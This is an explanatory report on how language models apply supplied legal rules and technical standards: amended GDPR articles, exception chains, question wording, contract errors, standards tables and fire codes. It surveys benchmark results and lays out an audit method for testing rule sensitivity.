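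The evidence on stronger models comes from related tasks. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks based on 500 long documents, which experts wrote and models could not have learned in training. The documents included the legal system of a fictional country and altered technical specifications. Without the document, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 24%. Ignoring the document was a common cause of failure. These tasks are much harder than checking a deadline, and stronger models have come out since, so the 24% is weak evidence of how often a current model would miss a changed rule.

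### When the supplied text contradicts training

When supplied text contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. Someone who gives a model a newly amended law creates this conflict on purpose. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier experiments got different results on which source models follow because they set up the conflict in different ways.

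The study put a false statement in front of each of 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a film. With only the statement and the question in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the conversation also included the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 85% and 84%, and to 72% and 71% for the best-known third of the facts.

The instructions mattered even more. All five models followed the document every time when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, with the document still supplied, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

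The GDPR's 72-hour limit is one of the best-known numbers in data protection law, so models may treat it as they treat facts about a famous film. If a compliance officer asks what the deadline is, gets "72 hours", and then pastes in an amended text, the earlier answer may affect the next one. Starting a new conversation avoids this. The comparison with films is limited, though, because the film trivia is one sentence long, while in legal work the changed number may be on page 40 and affect the verdict only through a calculation.

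*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that situation. The researchers replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects with invented ones. All nine models they tested did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, lost 7.8 points. In the three models whose results the researchers plotted in the main study, accuracy was lowest when about half of the details had been replaced. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap in GPT-OSS-20B, the model on which they varied it.

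Only 1 to 3% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real answer. Someone checking answers about an amended Article 33 therefore can't just search for "72", because the model may use the new number and make some other mistake.

Models have more trouble with the conflict when they must combine a changed premise with something they know from training. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models, for example, that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. On yes-or-no questions like this, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) were right about half the time. An amended definition can create the same problem if the model has to recall the articles that use it from memory, which is another reason to supply those articles.

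A model can also follow the supplied text too readily. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, such as whether one act repeals another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 71% correctly from memory and 98% with the real documents. When the researchers altered the dates, scope or relationships in the documents to point towards a wrong answer, it scored 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the prompt allowed it to disregard text that seemed misleading. A model that does well in an altered-rule test may therefore also apply an outdated or corrupted law, so someone still has to check that the supplied documents are current and accurate.

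### An audit with Article 33

A company can test its own system by changing one number in Article 33. Suppose the Lyon travel agency sent its notice to the CNIL 80 hours after becoming aware of its breach. Under the real text, the agency missed the 72-hour limit. If the tester changes 72 to 96 in the supplied text, the same notice is on time.

The question to the model should be narrow, such as "Under the supplied text, did the notice have to include reasons for the delay?" Article 33(1) requires reasons when the notice comes after the limit, so the answer depends only on the number of hours in the limit. "Did the agency comply?" is too broad, because Article 33 also requires notice without undue delay, and 80 hours could be too slow even with a 96-hour limit.

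The tester should also ask about notices sent after 60 and 100 hours, where the edit should make no difference:

| Notice sent after | Reasons required, 72-hour text | Reasons required, 96-hour text |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | No | No |
| 80 hours | Yes | No |
| 100 hours | Yes | Yes |

The answers for 80 hours are the ones that show whether the verdict depends on the text:

| With 72 hours | With 96 hours | What the pair suggests |
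|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The verdict followed the number in the text. |
| Yes | No, with a warning that the GDPR says 72 hours | The verdict followed the text, and the model also noticed that the text may be wrong. |
| Yes | Yes, citing 72 hours | The model probably used the rule from training, or a web search found the real article. |
| Yes | Yes, citing 96 hours | The model found the new number but applied it wrongly. |
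| No | No | The model got the real rule wrong, so the pair can't show whether it uses the text. |
| No | Yes | The verdict changed in the wrong direction. A simple count of changed verdicts would treat this as a success. |

For compliance work the second result is the best. An officer who has supplied a draft by mistake needs the warning, and it also shows that the model has compared the text with what it knows. The number that a model cites is only a clue to how it reached its verdict, because its explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. To repeat the audit:

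1. Use the same model version, instructions and search settings as the staff do. If the system can search the web, test it with that turned off as well, since it might find the real article.
2. Copy Article 33 and change both mentions of 72 hours in paragraph 1. The second is in the sentence about reasons for delay. Recital 85 and the EDPB's guidance repeat the limit, so change those too if they are in the source set.
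3. Write down the expected answers before running anything, and have a colleague check them.
4. Ask each of the six questions in a new conversation, ten times or more, and require a plain "yes" or "no" before or after the explanation. Note how often the answer varies when nothing has changed.
5. Compare the answers with the expected ones, and record the number each explanation cites and any warning.
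6. Repeat the test with 90 hours instead of 96, because 96 is also the figure in the EU's pending proposal and the model may know it from there.
7. Repeat it with the law's name and article numbers removed. If the model follows the altered text only then, its memory of the GDPR is probably getting in the way.
8. Do the same for other rules the company relies on, changing one detail at a time and choosing facts for which the change matters.
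9. Delete the altered texts afterwards, so that nobody uses them and no search step finds them.

If 17 of 20 such changes reverse the verdict when all 20 should, the system's rule sensitivity on those rules is 85%. The tester should report results on the control questions separately, because a verdict that changes at 60 or 100 hours is a mistake.

If the system gives more than one output, the tester needs to check them all. In a recorded test in *Jev-Guard* (2026), an edit cut the data retention limit from 90 days to 30, and the request was to keep data for 90 days. The system correctly changed its safety label to "unsafe", but its separate policy label was still "compliant". Comparing fixed "yes" or "no" answers is also safer than having another model grade the explanations, because the size of the measured effect can depend on the judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe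 the Input* (2026), texts based on counterfactual data scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true data when Kimi K3 was the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the effect was three to four times larger.

If the system fails, the easiest changes to try are letting the model reason before it answers and telling it to rely only on the supplied text. The prompt in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), for example, includes the instruction to apply the rules "AS GIVEN, even if they seem strange". It also includes a ban on adding disclaimers or correcting the text, which a compliance team should leave out because it would suppress the warning that the GDPR's actual deadline is 72 hours. The team needs to rerun the audit after any change to the model, the instructions or the search step.

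## Reading exceptions, definitions and words of obligation

A model's verdict can depend on the supplied rule and still be wrong because the model misread the rule. Many of the examples below come from Article 34 of the GDPR. Paragraph 1 requires the controller to tell people about a breach of their personal data without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. Paragraph 3 lists three conditions, any one of which removes that duty.

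### Small words that change the outcome

Article 4(2) of the GDPR counts storage as processing, so a company that keeps an old customer database still has duties even if it never opens the database and, in everyday English, could fairly say that it doesn't process the data. Contracts usually mark defined terms with capital letters, so "Services" may mean only the items listed in a schedule, while "services" a few lines later has its ordinary, wider meaning.

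"And" and "or" determine how many conditions must be met. The three conditions in Article 34(3) are alternatives, but the one about encryption has two parts joined by "and". The company must have put protective measures in place and applied them to the data in question. A company with an excellent encryption policy still fails this condition if the missing laptop wasn't encrypted. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that general-purpose models mark such requirements as met when only one part is satisfied. LegalOn sells a rival product, so its finding is a reason to test for this error but doesn't establish how common it is.

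"Subject to" and "notwithstanding" determine which of two clauses prevails when they conflict. If a permit says "Subject to condition 9, the operator may discharge cooling water", condition 9 overrides the permission. Replacing "subject to" with "notwithstanding" would make the permission override condition 9.

For a time limit, the reader needs to know what event starts it and how to count it. Article 34 sets no number of hours for telling individuals about a breach, so a model that applies the 72-hour limit from Article 33 adds a deadline that Article 34 does not contain. The counting rules may be in another law. EU Regulation 1182/71 includes weekends in a time limit but requires any period of two days or more to contain at least two working days. A company that discovers a breach on Friday evening therefore arguably has longer than 72 hours, though relying on that would be unwise.

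The verb shows how binding a sentence is. In the GDPR's articles, "shall" creates a duty. The recitals in its preamble mostly use "should" and impose no duties of their own. "May" usually gives a choice, as in Article 34(4), where the regulator may order a company to tell the people affected. But "may not" can be a prohibition or a statement that something might not happen. Even legally trained readers sometimes disagree about whether a provision is a duty, a permission, a prohibition or something else. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), such annotators' initial agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

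### Exceptions to exceptions

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on chains of exceptions to exceptions and named the typical failure "exception chain collapse". They have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine as an alternative to having a model apply the rules. But they published their scenarios and withdrew one finding when they couldn't reproduce it.

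The researchers wrote 225 scenarios in four areas. Two use real British naturalisation rules, one uses a made-up law on spacecraft crews, and one uses a made-up construction insurance policy modelled on London market clauses. Each model received the full rule and a list of facts, then answered whether the person or claim qualified. In most tests, the model answered three times and the majority answer counted.

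The spacecraft law requires crew to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. In symbols:

ready = A or (B and not C) or D

The basic requirement is 500 hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless they are on an orbital mission, and a separate veterans' exemption covers people with 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies only through the veterans' exemption. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person every time, apparently treating that exemption as dependent on age. Opus 4.6 also rejected a 60-year-old on an orbital mission who had 999 hours and a licence, even though this person met the basic requirement and didn't need the age exemption.

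The insurance chain is longer. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it covers damage that the defect causes to other property. It excludes damage done only to reach the defect, unless the project is £100 million or more. Even then, it excludes that damage if the defect was in the design, unless the project is £500 million or more.

All the models tested on the simplest naturalisation rules scored 100%. On the English-language requirement, which has several alternative routes, the three strongest models scored 100%, GPT-5-mini 98% and GPT-5-nano 49%. Simpson and colleagues ran the two harder areas in March and repeated most of the tests in April:

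| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | not repeated | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 98.5% | not tested | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 88.2% | not tested | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | not repeated | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 79.3% | 87.8% |

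The April insurance test had 74 scenarios instead of 58. The other two of the eight models took only parts of the harder tests. GPT-5-nano got 22 of 48 spacecraft scenarios right, and GPT-5.3 got 7 of 11 insurance scenarios with exception chains right.

The drop from the easy areas to the hard ones is consistent with depth causing the errors but doesn't prove that it does, because the areas also differ in subject and number of facts. Simpson and colleagues also wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed.

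The researchers call a model "confidently wrong" when it repeats the same wrong answer; they did not ask the models how sure they were. In March, they ran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft scenarios it had failed. All 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. By April the model failed only one spacecraft scenario, although its name and the prompt were the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the March failures were so consistent, so the provider had probably changed something. A company that tested the model in March would have had no notice of any such change.

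Simpson and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. It wrongly rejected four eligible people instead of seven, but it accepted 20 ineligible people, up from none. GPT-5.4, which had made no mistakes before, made one with the new prompt. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made no difference to Opus 4.6.

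More reasoning may help, though the evidence is thin. In 20 deliberately difficult insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, with no extended reasoning, and all 20 when set to reason a little. The one it missed by default concerned a gap between two kinds of cover. Opus 4.7 got 18 right. A non-lawyer wrote the expected answers and no insurance professional checked them, so some of the models' errors could be reasonable readings of the policy. The Aethis engine got every scenario right, but the answer key came from the same formal rules that the engine runs. Its score therefore shows that it follows its rules consistently, but not whether someone has translated a real law into code correctly.

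Chen and colleagues did more to separate the effect of nested exceptions from the effect of length. Their benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 items, including 95 from the GDPR. A model has to turn each provision into a tree showing which clause overrides which, with every branch tied to exact words in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 for connecting the parts correctly when there was no exception, 0.18 with one exception and 0.07 with an exception to an exception. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.24 to 0.13 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.24 to 0.10. Chen and colleagues report that the drop remained when they compared provisions of similar length.

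The low scores overstate the problem, because slightly different wording counts as an error. A looser measure of the trees' overall similarity did not fall with depth. Still, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored below 0.25 for connecting passages, even though about 77 to 79% of the passages they picked out were faithful to the source. An answer can therefore quote both a rule and its exception and still get the relationship between them wrong.

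### Where longer problems break

Even simple exceptions become difficult to apply when a case involves many of them. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) studied this in *OpenExempt* using American bankruptcy law, which lets people keep some of their property from creditors. For example, an exemption might protect up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. The available exemptions depend on where the person has lived, and several belongings may count toward the same limit.

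Legal experts encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states in a form that software can process, and labelled more than 500 belongings with the exemptions that apply to each. The software picks belongings, dates and addresses at random and turns them into a story using sentence templates that a legal professional has checked. A solver then finds the legally valid assignment of exemptions that protects the most value. This produces new problems with known answers with almost no extra work, so a model can't have memorised them. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that call for judgement, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", which would also exclude terms like the GDPR's "high risk".

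The benchmark has 9,765 problems, divided into five tasks that follow a lawyer's work:

1. Decide which state's exemptions are available, and whether the federal ones are.
2. Match each belonging to the exemptions that could cover it.
3. Work out how much each exemption would protect.
4. Calculate the smallest total that must be left unprotected.
5. Write out the best plan for the whole estate.

Servantez and colleagues varied the number of belongings and past homes, the amount of irrelevant detail, and how many of the earlier steps were already solved. In one story, a couple moves from Arizona to Wisconsin, and one of them then spends 28 days back in Arizona on a boating course, which has no effect on which state's law applies.

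The test covered 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On the final task, GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 at the basic level and 0.40 at the advanced level, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 0.52. Scores dropped suddenly as the number of past homes increased. The law goes by where the person lived during the 730 days before filing, and goes further back if they moved between states in that time. The six reasoning models were almost perfect with one past home and nearly as good with two, but each model's score fell by at least 0.145 when the number reached four.

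The number of belongings mattered less for the best models. GPT-5 lost only 0.034 points on the final task when the number rose from two to eight. Irrelevant details did little harm to the strongest models on the first four tasks but clearly lowered their scores on the fifth. Irrelevant facts can therefore have little effect on a tool's performance in a short test but reduce its accuracy in a real case.

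Many wrong plans began with an early mistake, since giving a model the correct answers to earlier steps usually helped with later ones. But four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the unprotected total when they were given the correct exemptions or values. Breaking a legal question into steps is often good advice, but this result is a reason to test whether it helps the model in use.

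### When the wording of the question changes the reading

A reader who understands a clause should reach the same conclusion whether asked "Is this covered?" or "Is this not covered?" Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this, using 138 insurance scenarios, in *Prompting from the bench* (earlier titled *Not Ready for the Bench*). In one scenario, a policy covers car accessories, and the question is whether that includes a GPS device damaged inside the car. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", adding "not", asking whether the model agreed or disagreed, and offering the answers as options A and B.

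None of the 15 models gave consistent readings across nine wordings of the question. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same reading under all nine. The larger Llama model's rate of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points when it was asked whether it agreed that the person was not covered, rather than covered. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same reading under at least seven wordings in 125 scenarios, but under all nine in only five.

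Some of these questions would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, answers agreed fully in only a third of cases. The exact rates are a poor guide to current models, because the models tested are old and the researchers scored the first word of the answer, which gave the models no chance to reason. The test takes minutes to repeat on a current model.

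A model's answer can change even when the question stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same 500 hard questions based on real court cases. All three sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with the temperature set to zero. Molfetta and colleagues found that superficial formatting also affects legal models.

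A model's reading of a rule can also depend on the language the rule is written in. Chen and colleagues gave three models 500 Chinese provisions along with their official English translations. The trees for the two versions often had different structures, with agreement scores between 0.30 and 0.38 out of 1. The GDPR's 24 official language versions have equal legal force, so a model could give the Lyon travel agency different verdicts depending on whether it read the French or the English text.

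### Planted mistakes in contracts

Companies also use models to find drafting errors, such as a defined term that changes meaning halfway through a contract. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted such errors in real American contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. The five kinds of error were ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and direct contradiction. Each came in two versions, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. A Gemini model wrote the changes, and Gemini prompts filtered out weak ones. Three language-technology researchers then checked a quarter of the data and accepted 98.6% of that sample.

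The four models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, were small or already ageing in 2025. On the larger group of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered documents, but the published scores imply that it also flagged roughly 95% of the unaltered ones. Only about half of its yes-or-no answers were right. Some of the flags on unaltered contracts may have been justified, since real contracts contain mistakes, but a reviewer learns little from a warning that appears on nearly every document. When a planted flaw broke a law, the models named the right law less than 14% of the time.

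*ContractScrub* is a newer test that uses flawed contracts written by hand by experienced lawyers. According to *Thomson* (2026), which uses it to evaluate models, it has 3,014 items in 44 contracts. The items include 689 capitalised terms that the contract never defines and 317 defined terms that should be capitalised but aren't. Only one frontier model found more than 60% of the items on average across the categories. ContractScrub differs too much from CLAUSE to show whether models have improved since then, but its results suggest that the difficulty isn't confined to small models.

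### The lost laptop and the leaked key

Suppose an employee of the Lyon agency leaves a laptop on a train on 2 March. The laptop holds the passport numbers of 300 customers, but its disk is strongly encrypted, the key is safe and the office has a backup. The agency has to document the loss but doesn't have to notify the CNIL or the customers.

On 20 March the agency learns that someone broke into a mailbox containing the key. The laptop is still missing. The agency asks a model whether it must now tell its customers.

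A hasty reader of Article 34(3)(a) stops at the words "such as encryption". Because the agency had encrypted the disk, the exception seems to apply. The grammar makes this reading easy to reach, since the provision requires that the controller "has implemented" measures and that those measures "were applied".

The same sentence describes these measures as ones that make the data unintelligible to anyone not authorised to see it. Encryption no longer does that once a stranger has the key. The EDPB's breach guidelines support this reading, since under them a company may have to give notice after all if the key later turns out to be compromised. The exception fails because its own condition is no longer met, even though Article 34 contains no clause that says "unless the key leaks". A model that looks only for words like "unless" and "except" will therefore miss the failure.

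The reading isn't finished there, because the other two conditions in paragraph 3 might still excuse the agency:

tell each customer = H and not (E or S or P)

H means that a high risk is likely, E that the data is still unintelligible to outsiders, S that later steps have removed the high risk, and P that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. Someone may now have both the laptop and the key to the passport numbers, so H is probably true and E is false. The agency has not wiped the laptop remotely, so S is false. Writing to 300 known customers would not take disproportionate effort, so P is false. Even if P were true, the agency would still have to make a public announcement or do something equally effective. The agency must therefore tell the customers without undue delay.

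It must also notify the CNIL, because a risk is no longer unlikely. Article 33 does not specify when the 72 hours begin if the risk appears weeks after the loss. The safest course is to notify at once, and no later than 72 hours after learning about the key, and to explain the sequence of events.

### Checks for misreadings

A tester can use the laptop case much like the Article 33 audit, except that the rule stays the same and the facts change:

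| Facts | Notify the CNIL? | Tell the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Key safe, backup available | No | No |
| Key leaked, laptop still missing | Yes | Yes |
| Key leaked, but the agency can prove it had already wiped the laptop | No | No |
| Key leaked, and the laptop held only names and travel dates | Yes | Probably not |

A model that answers "no" throughout the second row has based its answer on the word "encryption" alone. One that answers "yes" in the third has failed to account for the effect of the wipe. The evidence supports testing cases where an exception actually applies, because both models Chen and colleagues examined were less accurate on those cases than on all cases whose text contained an exception. The rows with a "no" matter just as much, because testing only eligible people would have made Simpson and colleagues' improved prompt look successful.

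Having the model write out the conditions separately makes its reading easier to inspect but doesn't reliably correct errors. When Chen and colleagues added a tree of the rule to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on cases with an active exception rose from 26% to 32%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 42% to 38%. Training on the task has helped more. Singh et al. (2026) report in *COMPACT* that models correctly answered 34 to 57% of contract questions involving several clauses, and that training added 22 to 43 percentage points on compliance tasks.

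An ordinary text search is a useful check on how a model reads definitions and verbs. It can list every capitalised term without a definition, and every "shall", "should" and "may" in the clauses that the answer cites, so that a person can compare them with the model's summary. It won't show whether the model has understood them. Dates are best left to a calculator once someone has decided which event starts the time limit. A company that uses a model to look for drafting errors should include some error-free contracts in its tests and count the false alarms.

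Purushothama and colleagues' results show that asking a question again in the opposite form exposes unstable readings. Matching answers are weaker evidence that a reading is correct, since Opus 4.6 repeated its wrong answers 70 times out of 70. Asking several different models has a similar weakness. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the regulation did not address a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models took the majority's reading or one close to it. A company that polled those models would have seen broad agreement and missed a point on which qualified lawyers differ. It would be more likely to find the disagreement by asking one model to make the best case for the opposite reading and having a lawyer review that case.

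## Reading technical standards, tables and building codes

Engineers also check products and buildings against technical standards. These mix requirements with advice and explanation, whereas nearly every article of a statute has legal force. The limit that decides whether a product or building complies is often in a table, a footnote or a drawing.

### Which parts of a standard bind

Standards bodies call text normative if it sets requirements and informative if it only explains or advises, as notes and examples do. An annex can be either, and its heading shows which.

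ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission share drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, that define the main verbs in their standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A product that ignores a "should" can still conform, so a model that reads it as "shall" will report a failure that doesn't exist. Readers used to legislation can misread "must", because many modern statutes use it for ordinary duties, while ISO drafters keep it for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law. The body that writes the internet's technical standards gives "must" and "shall" the same meaning. A model therefore has to identify whose conventions apply before it interprets a verb.

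Under the ISO/IEC rules, a footnote to a table can contain a requirement, but a note to a table can't. Software that discards everything below a table's last row may therefore omit a requirement.

A standard lists its normative references near the front. If a clause requires a test "in accordance with" one of them, the relevant part of that document becomes part of the requirement. A document listed only in the bibliography is further reading. Informative text can still matter for compliance. For example, European standards that support EU legislation usually have an informative annex showing which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and a manufacturer who relies on the standard needs it.

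### Reviewing Chinese national standards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, tested whether models can spot violations of such conventions. They planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 in each. A model read a whole standard and listed the errors it found. For each error, it had to name the section, the review dimension (one of five, such as terminology) and the error type (one of 25). A finding counted only if all three were right.

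The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6-sol, found 52% of the errors. Human reviewers (two experts and three trained graduate students) found 83% in a separate sample. The humans found at least ten errors in 85% of their documents, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol's scores are based on 46 documents, so its narrow lead over GPT-5.5, which found 51%, means little.

Models were better at locating an error than at diagnosing it. Wang and colleagues compared six models step by step in the main study, and all six succeeded less often when they had to name the dimension as well as the section, and less often still when they also had to name the error type. For example, a model might flag the right clause but call the problem one of terminology when the clause has the wrong verb.

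| What the model had to check | Example of an error | Errors found by the best model in each row |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The body covers products outside the stated scope | 82% |
| Structure | An annex has the wrong label, normative or informative | 76% |
| Normative references | A standard that the text relies on is missing from the list | 60% |
| Words of obligation | "May" appears where the clause needs "shall" | 42% |
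| Terminology | Two terms refer to the same concept | 26% |

Changing "shall" to "should" can leave a sensible recommendation, so some of these errors may be impossible to detect from the document alone. The 42% also doesn't measure how often models understand "shall" when they apply a finished standard. The structure figure is also hard to interpret, because the published list of structural error types differs from the one in the models' prompt.

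The study provides little evidence about false alarms. Its overall score penalizes them, but a model that added 100 wrong findings to a document would lose only 7.5% of its score for that document. That penalty is much too small to reflect the trouble they would cause someone who has to check every finding.

Wang and colleagues then built a system that combines several specialised prompts with ordinary text searches. The searches pull out every sentence containing a word that expresses obligation, compare the cited standards with the reference list, and index where each defined term appears. Using GPT-5.5, the system found 73% of the errors, up from 51%.

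### How well models read tables

Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, tested how well models read the tables in mobile network standards. They collected 2,220 tables from 13 specifications of 3GPP, the partnership that writes those standards. About 28% of the tables have headers on several levels, and 38% have footnotes that qualify the values.

Software can easily damage merged cells that a person would read without difficulty. In one 3GPP table, a single cell gives a satellite altitude of 600 km for four columns. If a converter puts the number in the first column and leaves the other three blank, a model may read the standard as giving no altitude for those three columns.

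Language models drafted 3,000 multiple-choice questions about the tables. Automatic checks and a review by eight experts reduced these to 817, and the published test has 500. Half of the 500 are classed as difficult and require several steps of reasoning. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final one.

Without the right table in the prompt, no general-purpose model scored above 41%, and guessing would give about 20%. With it, the best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 92.6% overall and 86.4% on the difficult half, which implies almost 99% on the other half. Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 85.6% overall and 72% on the difficult half.

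Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. Qwen3-32B's single answers were right 95% of the time when it had to look up one value, 87% when it had to compare values, and 63% when it had to satisfy several criteria at once. Compliance questions are often of the last type, since the right limit may depend on the product, its use and the test conditions. Accuracy also fell from 100% on small tables to 88% on large ones. Ezzakri and colleagues did not report separate results for tables with footnotes, so their figures don't show how often models miss a footnote.

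One wrong answer shows that a model can read a table correctly and still misuse it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to choose which of five index numbers meant a configuration with four layers. It correctly reported that the range for four layers was 424 to 703 and that 704 to 1,024 was reserved. It then rejected 513, which is inside the range, and chose 1,022, which is reserved.

All 20 models in the study have open weights, meaning anyone can download them, and stronger models are now available, so the results don't show how the best current models would score. But the test was easier than most real work, because the models received the right table and had only five answers to choose from.

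Specialized training did not replace general reasoning ability. When tested without the table, a small model improved from 26% to 58% after training on 3GPP documents and beat every general-purpose model. With the table supplied, it reached only 65%, far behind Qwen3-32B.

### Which table format to use

The researchers also gave models the same tables in different formats. HTML, the language of web pages, can record which cells span several rows or columns. JSON attaches a label to each value. Markdown separates the columns with vertical bars and has no standard way to show a merged cell. The table below gives the average length in tokens and each model's accuracy for each format.

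| Format | Tokens per table | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 1,224 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 79.8% | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| JSON | 893 | 90.4% | 91.0% | 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| Markdown | 707 | 90.4% | 90.2% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 79.6% |
| Image | 11,607 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 77.2% | 53.8% |
| HTML and JSON | 2,117 | 92.6% | 91.0% | 82.4% | 87.4% | 81.8% |

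HTML was the best format for most models, but the differences between text formats were small. Qwen3-32B answered only eight more questions out of 500 correctly with HTML than with Markdown. Pictures of the tables gave much worse results and used about nine times as many tokens as HTML. Both models tested with pictures are fairly old, so a company with scanned standards should test its own model before ruling out images.

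Some content has no good text version. A standard may use a drawing to define where to measure a width, and ordinary text extraction drops the drawing. A person then has to supply the drawing as an image, or write out what it requires and have an engineer check the wording.

### The Hong Kong fire code

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's code of practice for fire safety in buildings. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them. The final set has 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions.

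When the prompt named the Hong Kong code, proprietary models answered 80 to 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and open-weight models 66 to 79%. Architects and fire engineers then graded the open answers of four models, one of them in two modes:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answers, accuracy | Open answers, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 66% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 89% | 64% | 74% |
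| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 57% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from the form of the question. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is on the page and a model can rule out the others. One open question asks whether the main exit door of a restaurant for 80 people may swing inward. A full answer has to state that the door must open outward because it serves more than 30 people. It should also mention that the door must open without a key, and that any vestibule added to protect the pavement must keep the required exit width. A model that answers only "no, it must open outward" is correct but leaves out conditions that the architect needs.

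The two percentages also measure different things. The multiple-choice score is the share of correct answers. For open answers, the experts chose a description of each answer, and each description had a fixed score: 100% for a fully accurate answer, 90% for a minor inaccuracy, 80% for citing a real but irrelevant clause, 60% for omitting critical information, 30% for fabrication and 0% for a fundamental misunderstanding. A model that omitted critical information from every answer would score 60%, even though an architect couldn't safely use any of its answers. The 66% average therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the answers were right, and Qiu and colleagues report that most had major issues.

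The prompts named the fire code but did not supply its text, so the study mostly measured what the models remembered. The answer to an open-ended question often depends on an exact figure or exception, which is harder to recall than to recognise in a list. The TeleTables results suggest that supplying the code could help a good deal, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this. When the prompts did not name the jurisdiction, Grok-4's multiple-choice score fell from 90% to 84%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 86% to 81%.

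The expert grades are uncertain. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed too much about the answers. On the rest, agreement was moderate, at 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Some experts also graded more harshly because they knew an AI had written the answers. Automatic scoring was no substitute, since none of the four measures of similarity to the reference answer correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy grades.

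### Checking building models

Architects increasingly deliver a building information model (BIM), a digital 3D model in which each wall, door or parking bay carries data such as its type and size. In principle, software can check every object against the building code. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) divide this work into interpreting the rule, preparing the building model, running the check and reporting the result. They consider interpreting the rule the hardest stage.

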